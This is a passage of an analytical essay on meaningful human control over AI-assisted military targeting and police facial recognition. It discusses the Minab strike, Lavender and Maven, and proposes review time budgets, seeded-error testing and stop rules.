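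If investigators applied the same reasoning to Minab, every approver who relied on the old entry could escape criminal blame, and only the people who maintained it might face discipline. The committee's approach is fair to a pilot, who can't check an address in flight, but it is harder to defend for a commander who approves hundreds of planned strikes and could order a fresh check of each site.

After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. It disciplined no one for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

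Police cases such as those in Detroit and Pasco County have led more to payouts than to punishment. Kilmer is being sued personally, but officers who lose such cases seldom pay. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases against police in the places she studied.

Police departments can also reduce their own liability with a good written policy. American law makes a city liable only if its own policy, custom or deliberate neglect caused the violation, not simply because it employed the officer. Florence's rule against relying on face matches alone counted against Kilmer, and it could help the city if Osorio sued it. Fargo had no such rule and may be easier to hold responsible. An unenforced rule might therefore protect the department more than the public, unless the plaintiff can show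 that supervisors knew officers were ignoring it.

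## What would meaningful human control require?

Most legal rules on targeting and arrest specify what evidence an approval needs, but not what the approver must do with it. Campaigners, defence analysts and philosophers have tried to fill this gap with the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to decide on the use of force with enough understanding, time and authority to be answerable for it.

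### Where the phrase came from

In 2013 the British government told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British weapons campaign group, replied that this promise ruled out almost nothing, because somebody always sets the terms of a weapon's mission. A 2011 Ministry of Defence note had described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" for the drone to fire by itself.

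In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 (2013) asked for meaningful human control over each attack. Operators and planners would need to know about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why that target was suggested. A person would have to start the attack with a positive act, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

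The Israeli officer B., who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, performed the positive act. But by his account, nobody required him to know why the software had suggested a man. Article 36's first definition would have ruled out his approval, although the group was campaigning against weapons that fire by themselves. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, later made it a basic premise that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not control.

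In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, proposed a stricter standard, under which commanders would have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that soldiers have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be recalled. They studied how armed forces already use weapons and concluded that control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon is tested, and the operators trained, well enough for them to control it.

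This version lets people rely on one another, so a pilot who bombs a planned target need not have verified it personally. Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on others does not mean "blind trust". At Minab, the lawyer, the commander and the crew could each have relied on colleagues in this way. Such reliance fails if nobody checked the target, so someone must be able to say who verified which fact.

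In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) contrasts a trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action, and is clearly in control, with an untrained, uninformed person who presses a button whenever a light goes on, and is "merely a human rubber stamp" and probably a scapegoat too. Between these extremes, one government could require human approval of every action, another could require only that a human be able to veto actions, and a third could regard the original programming as enough control.

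Crootof thinks this vagueness is useful, because states often agree on a broad principle first and work out its meaning later. Her one limit is that nobody should interpret the principle in a way that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians. For example, a rule that favoured crewed bombers over precision-guided missiles for the sake of control might lead to more deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but have not yet agreed on what makes control meaningful.

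### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone watching Roger Federer about to win a Wimbledon final leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, sees him win and switches off. Play then resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief that Federer won this year is true and reasonable, but for Nozick it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost. An approver who signs off a correct target from an old file is in the same position, and the counterfactual test of nominal approval works in a similar way.

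In an attack, tracking requires the people and software together to respond to both the facts and the relevant human reasons. For example, they must report correctly whether children are at the target. If the commander would call off the attack because of the children, the report must lead to the attack being called off.

A system can appear to track the right thing while tracking something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. In B.'s example of a militant who gives his phone to his brother, Lavender would be tracking the phone rather than the militant.

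The condition doesn't require good human reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. If the Israeli army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, strikes within that limit followed the commanders' reasons. Better control would have helped the men wrongly identified as militants, but not the families of correctly identified militants.

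Tracing deals with responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems with many designers and users, requiring that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who properly understands it. Users have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

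Some Centcom staff who relied on Maven reportedly misunderstood it, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. If someone else knew that it couldn't, responsibility traces back to that person, and an investigator should ask why the staff didn't know. Tracing responsibility identifies who is answerable, but it doesn't guarantee punishment. Crootof notes that a well-informed commander could deploy a well-tested weapon that breaks the law of war without anybody acting wilfully, and no one would then be liable under international criminal law. She proposes "war torts", a system of liability that would recognise the state's fault and compensate victims.

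Neither condition sets a minimum level of reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that to a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but they do say that a system's responsiveness must be demonstrable, so somebody has to test it. McCoy, Burkell and colleagues explore meaningful human control beyond weapons in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*. The idea transfers easily to policing, where the question would be whether an arrest would still have gone ahead if the suspect had been innocent.

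### Eight requirements

The theories and the reported failures together suggest eight practical requirements.

| Requirement | Reported failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence seen before the machine's answer | Fargo detectives compared faces after software had suggested Angela Lipps |
| Corroboration | A Kentucky detective allegedly had only a face match against Alain Osorio |
| Current data with a named owner | The database still listed the Minab school as military |
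| Enough time per case | B. spent about 20 seconds on each name |
| Power to refuse without penalty | Superiors shouted at Israeli officers for more targets |
| A recorded reason | Osorio's warrant application mentioned only "investigative tools" |
| Disclosure to those affected | Police left face searches out of their notes |
| A stop rule after grave error | US forces kept using Maven after the Minab strike |

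Independent evidence is most useful if the reviewer sees it first. An imagery analyst could describe a recent picture of a building without seeing its label in the database. Anyone asked to identify the building at Minab from its painted walls and football pitch might well have written "school". In a face search, the examiner could note the person's build, tattoos and hairline before seeing any candidate.

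The experiment by Howard and colleagues supports this order, because volunteers needed less resemblance to accept that two faces matched when the pair was labeled a match. But having reviewers commit to an answer first isn't enough. Holbrook's participants did that and still reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed, probably because they had only a fleeting memory to check. The West Point cadets also answered first, but they could look at the picture again.

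Corroboration from an independent source can remove a large share of errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and a second source supports 90% of the correct names and 20% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the names it supports would leave 810 correct names and 20 wrong ones. The error rate would fall from 10% to 2.4%, but 90 correct names would be lost. If the second source had copied its data from the first, it would support nearly everything and the error rate would barely change. Each file should record where every item came from, so that two copies of one record count as one. In Fargo, such a record might have shown whether two agencies had searched the same fake identity card.

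Every database entry that can lead to a strike or an arrest needs a named owner visible to the user and an expiry date. The expiry date should be counted from the date of the underlying evidence, not from the last review. People reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without updating its entry, so a "last reviewed" date would have made the entry look more current than it was. Under an evidence-based expiry date, an entry relying on a seven-year-old image would have expired no matter how many people had signed off on it since.

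### Refusals, reasons and disclosure

A reviewer's refusal must stop the action. Reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled a false gun alert, but the police came anyway because other people had received it too. Software could prevent this by sending an alert to others only after someone has validated it. Reviewers also need protection from their superiors. Approving and refusing should take the same amount of paperwork, and nobody should rate reviewers by how many recommendations they approve. West Fargo's refusal to charge Lipps shows that police can reject a match, but one case is weak evidence for any particular rule.

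Reviewers should record what evidence, apart from the software's output, supports their decision. If Osorio's account is right, the detective who sought his arrest would have had nothing to write. The accountability experiment with pilots gives little reason to expect that writing reasons will make reviewers much more accurate. The record mainly helps investigators. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, investigators of the mistaken Kabul strike in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can follow how an AI system arrived at a target, the military cannot learn from a mistake in the same way. Because a language model can write a plausible reason in seconds, the system should also log which images and files the reviewer opened.

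Police could tell suspects and judges that software supplied the name, which photograph they searched and how many other candidates the search returned. This would be fair, and it would help catch errors, because a wrongly accused person often has the best independent evidence. Bank records cleared Lipps, and work records cleared Osorio and Jalil Richardson. The rule would have to apply to every case, or officers would learn that it is easier to keep quiet. Disclosure would not oblige anyone to listen to the suspect, though, and Robert Dillon denied involvement months before police arrested him.

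An army cannot warn a target in advance, but it can later tell families how it chose the target and publish the number of mistakes it has found.

### The time budget

The time available for each case depends on the number of reviewers and cases. Suppose a targeting staff has 30 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and a proper check takes 45 minutes. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day, enough for 320 cases. If commanders want 1,000 cases a day, they need 94 reviewers or must cut each check to 14.4 minutes.

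| Reviewers | Minutes per check | Cases cleared per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 320 |
| 94 | 45 | 1,002 |
| 30 | 14.4 | 1,000 |
| 30, with two separate checks per case | 45 each | 160 |

The 45 minutes is an assumption. In a face-matching experiment, people relied more on automation when hurried, which supports allowing more time but doesn't show how much is enough. To find out, an institution would have to time its own reviewers and measure the errors they catch.

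Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in 45 minutes but only 40% in 14.4 minutes. The slower staff would approve about six wrong recommendations a day and the faster staff about 60. The faster staff would also approve about three times as many correct ones, so commanders would be tempted to choose the shorter check.

A firm cap of 320 leaves 680 recommendations over each day. If they lapse, the cap limits how much force the army can use. If they go ahead unless someone objects, humans move from in the loop to on the loop and the cap achieves nothing. Someone also has to choose which 320 cases to review. If software ranks the recommendations, the ranking determines which options a commander sees, a problem War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap". Reviewers could reduce it by taking some cases from lower in the ranking.

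A cap on reviews does not prevent a large opening attack. The 30 reviewers could check 1,000 planned targets in just over three days, and the army could then strike them all in a single day. Because the information would have aged by then, someone should look at a new image of each site just before the attack. At five minutes per image, 11 people could do this in one shift.

The War on the Rocks article treats the average of 86 seconds between US strikes on Iran as the time available for each decision. With 94 reviewers, each decision could get 45 minutes at the same rate of strikes. The time is so short because of the choice to employ fewer people.

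Commanders under pressure for results have the strongest motive to lift the cap. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for "maximum lethality" and complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A police chief with a backlog of thefts has a similar but weaker motive. Either could formally keep the cap but evade it by approving names in batches or counting trainees as reviewers. Someone outside the unit who gets no credit for its output should therefore set the minimum time, and the software should report the actual time spent.

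Congress could impose such a rule, but so far it has mostly asked questions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which cannot write laws, held a hearing on 16 September. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the witnesses told lawmakers human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

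*Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials a week later with concerns that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggested questions for Congress to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The most useful answers would give the number of reviewers, the minutes they spent on each target and the number of targets they refused.

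### Measuring review with seeded errors

Review time measures effort, but a reviewer can spend 45 minutes looking at the wrong thing. Seeded errors are recommendations known to be wrong that are mixed in with real ones to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airport security services use a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice.

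The sample must be fairly large. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate probably lies between 72% and 88% (a 95% margin of error). Narrowing the margin to five points either way takes about 250 seeded errors. If 5% of the 320 daily cases are seeded, reviewers will see 16 a day and reach 250 in about 16 days. Reviewing those 16 cases takes time away from real ones.

Testing individuals takes much longer, because each reviewer would see only about one seeded error every two days. Seeing 30 would take about eight weeks, and a reviewer who caught them all might still miss nearly one error in ten. A reviewer would have to catch about 300 in a row to show a miss rate below 1%. The method therefore suits whole units better than individuals, except for detecting very bad reviewers.

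A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every seeded error, so the test also needs recommendations known to be correct. These let the institution measure how often reviewers refuse correct recommendations, a rate the error formula also requires.

Seeded errors have to resemble the mistakes the software makes. A woman's name is easy to insert into a list of male militants, and by B.'s account his check would have caught it, but that check would have missed a borrowed phone. The institution can also seed only errors it already understands, so a good score is little evidence that reviewers would catch others. The best seeded errors would come from past mistakes, such as lookalikes in closed police cases and buildings that had changed use.

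Seeding errors into 5% of cases probably also makes reviewers more watchful, because errors become more common, so the measured catch rate may not last if the seeding stops. An institution could avoid this problem by seeding errors permanently.

An error planted to test reviewers could be dangerous if they approve it. A fake target must never reach a crew, even if someone misses its cancellation. An army could run the test on archived targets, in a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. Police could use photographs of consenting volunteers, and software should block any planted case before a detective can use it in a warrant application.

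### A stop rule

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the relevant AI system for comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approvals and a public explanation of the system's role would follow. He compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure must stop releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem. The ICRC has similarly recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

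Hudson's rule could have affected much of the war with Iran. On 6 March, six days after the Minab strike, reports appeared that an initial military inquiry pointed to American responsibility. More than half of the strikes in the war's first month came after 11 March, though nobody knows how many relied on equally old entries. Suspending every use of Maven would have meant suspending most of the campaign, which no government at war is likely to accept. A narrower pause would be easier to defend: commanders could have stopped striking any site whose entry rested on old imagery until someone had looked at a new picture.

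An army that doesn't investigate its strikes, as reportedly happened after strikes on junior suspects in Gaza, will never trigger a rule that depends on known harm. The rule so needs a second trigger that doesn't depend on finding victims, such as a fall in the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. Police could use the discovery of a wrongful arrest as a trigger, but these arrests often come to light only through a lawyer, so police would also need regular audits of warrants.

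The defence bill drafted by the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports target development and recommends attacks. Hudson calls this a start, but the bill would not require a pause after a disaster.

### Control before there is a list

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses what people should control, which could be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Software that recommends targets adds choices made before an attack. In Gaza, the most important of these reportedly concerned the score threshold and the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill.

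A commander who lowers the threshold for a target list should see the error rate among the names that the change adds. Suppose the first 1,000 names on a list are 5% wrong, and a lower threshold adds another 1,000 that are 25% wrong. The average for the whole list is 15%, which understates the error rate among the added names. Someone should sign for the 25% error rate, and the permission should expire so that the commander has to decide again. The same applies to police chiefs, who choose how large a gallery to search and how weak a match to accept.

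Whoever sets a limit on civilian deaths should also record their name, their reason and the date. Whoever decides to deploy a system should do the same, and should specify the place, the kind of target and the conditions for switching it off. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, cites a similar list from Article 36, which says control should cover when, where and how people use weapons, against whom, and with what effects.

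Some judgments can't be settled in advance. A War on the Rocks article gives the example of an enemy commander who is about to disappear and whom an army could lawfully kill, but who is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. British doctrine separates the legal adviser's question of whether the army could strike from the policy adviser's question of whether it should. The article urges allied governments to agree now on which of these judgments must stay human, before the software is fully built into their procedures.

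### Objections

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he described an interceptor in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in its first 90 seconds, before it released decoys. That would leave no time for a 45-minute human review.

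He is right about missile defence. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries that already have defensive systems that can fire without approval of each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules, deciding when to switch them on and supervising them. But his argument does not extend to planned strikes on buildings. The Minab school had stood next to the base for years, and the United States chose the day of the attack. The difficult cases are in between, such as a mobile missile launcher that may fire within minutes. In these cases, commanders could authorise attacks in advance on a narrow type of target, in a limited area and for a few hours.

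Going from 30 reviewers to 94 would cost $9.6 million a year if each of the 64 new reviewers cost $150,000 (an invented figure). That is less than 0.02% of the $55 billion the Pentagon has requested for its autonomous warfare group in 2027. Skilled people are harder to find than the money. Jack Shanahan said he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017, and an army can't train 64 good analysts in a week. A small police force has fewer cases, and a few hours of checking costs much less than a lawsuit like Lipps's.

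Delaying a strike for review can also lead to deaths, if the target uses the time to attack. Suppose 10 of 100 targets are wrong, reviewers catch half of those errors, and each wrong strike would kill six civilians. The review saves 30 lives, so it is worth doing unless more than 30 people die because of the delay or because reviewers wrongly reject correct targets. Waiting to strike an empty headquarters does almost no harm, but waiting to strike a launcher could allow a single attack that kills 30 people. Commanders should therefore set different minimum review times for different kinds of target before a battle, when there is less pressure for results.

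An article in War on the Rocks argues that armies can't maintain their current form of oversight at machine speed and should use AI to improve it. An AI "red team" would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This is promising only if the red team has information the first system lacks, such as public maps. Staff might also treat a lack of objections as clearance, as some reportedly did with Maven, so commanders should test the red team with deliberately planted errors too. The article acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

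Human reviewers can make an accurate system worse by introducing more errors than they fix. The risk grows as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn in *Humans in the Loop* against the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

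Where human review does more harm than good, the institution can narrow the reviewer's job to looking for specific facts that the software lacks, such as a suspect's alibi or a playground near a target. The reviewer would reject a recommendation only on finding such a fact, without judging the whole case again. If reviewers still miss almost all the errors planted to test them, the institution should stop presenting their signatures as a safeguard. The person who chose the software and set its threshold should sign for the whole list of recommendations, with its measured error rate written above the signature.
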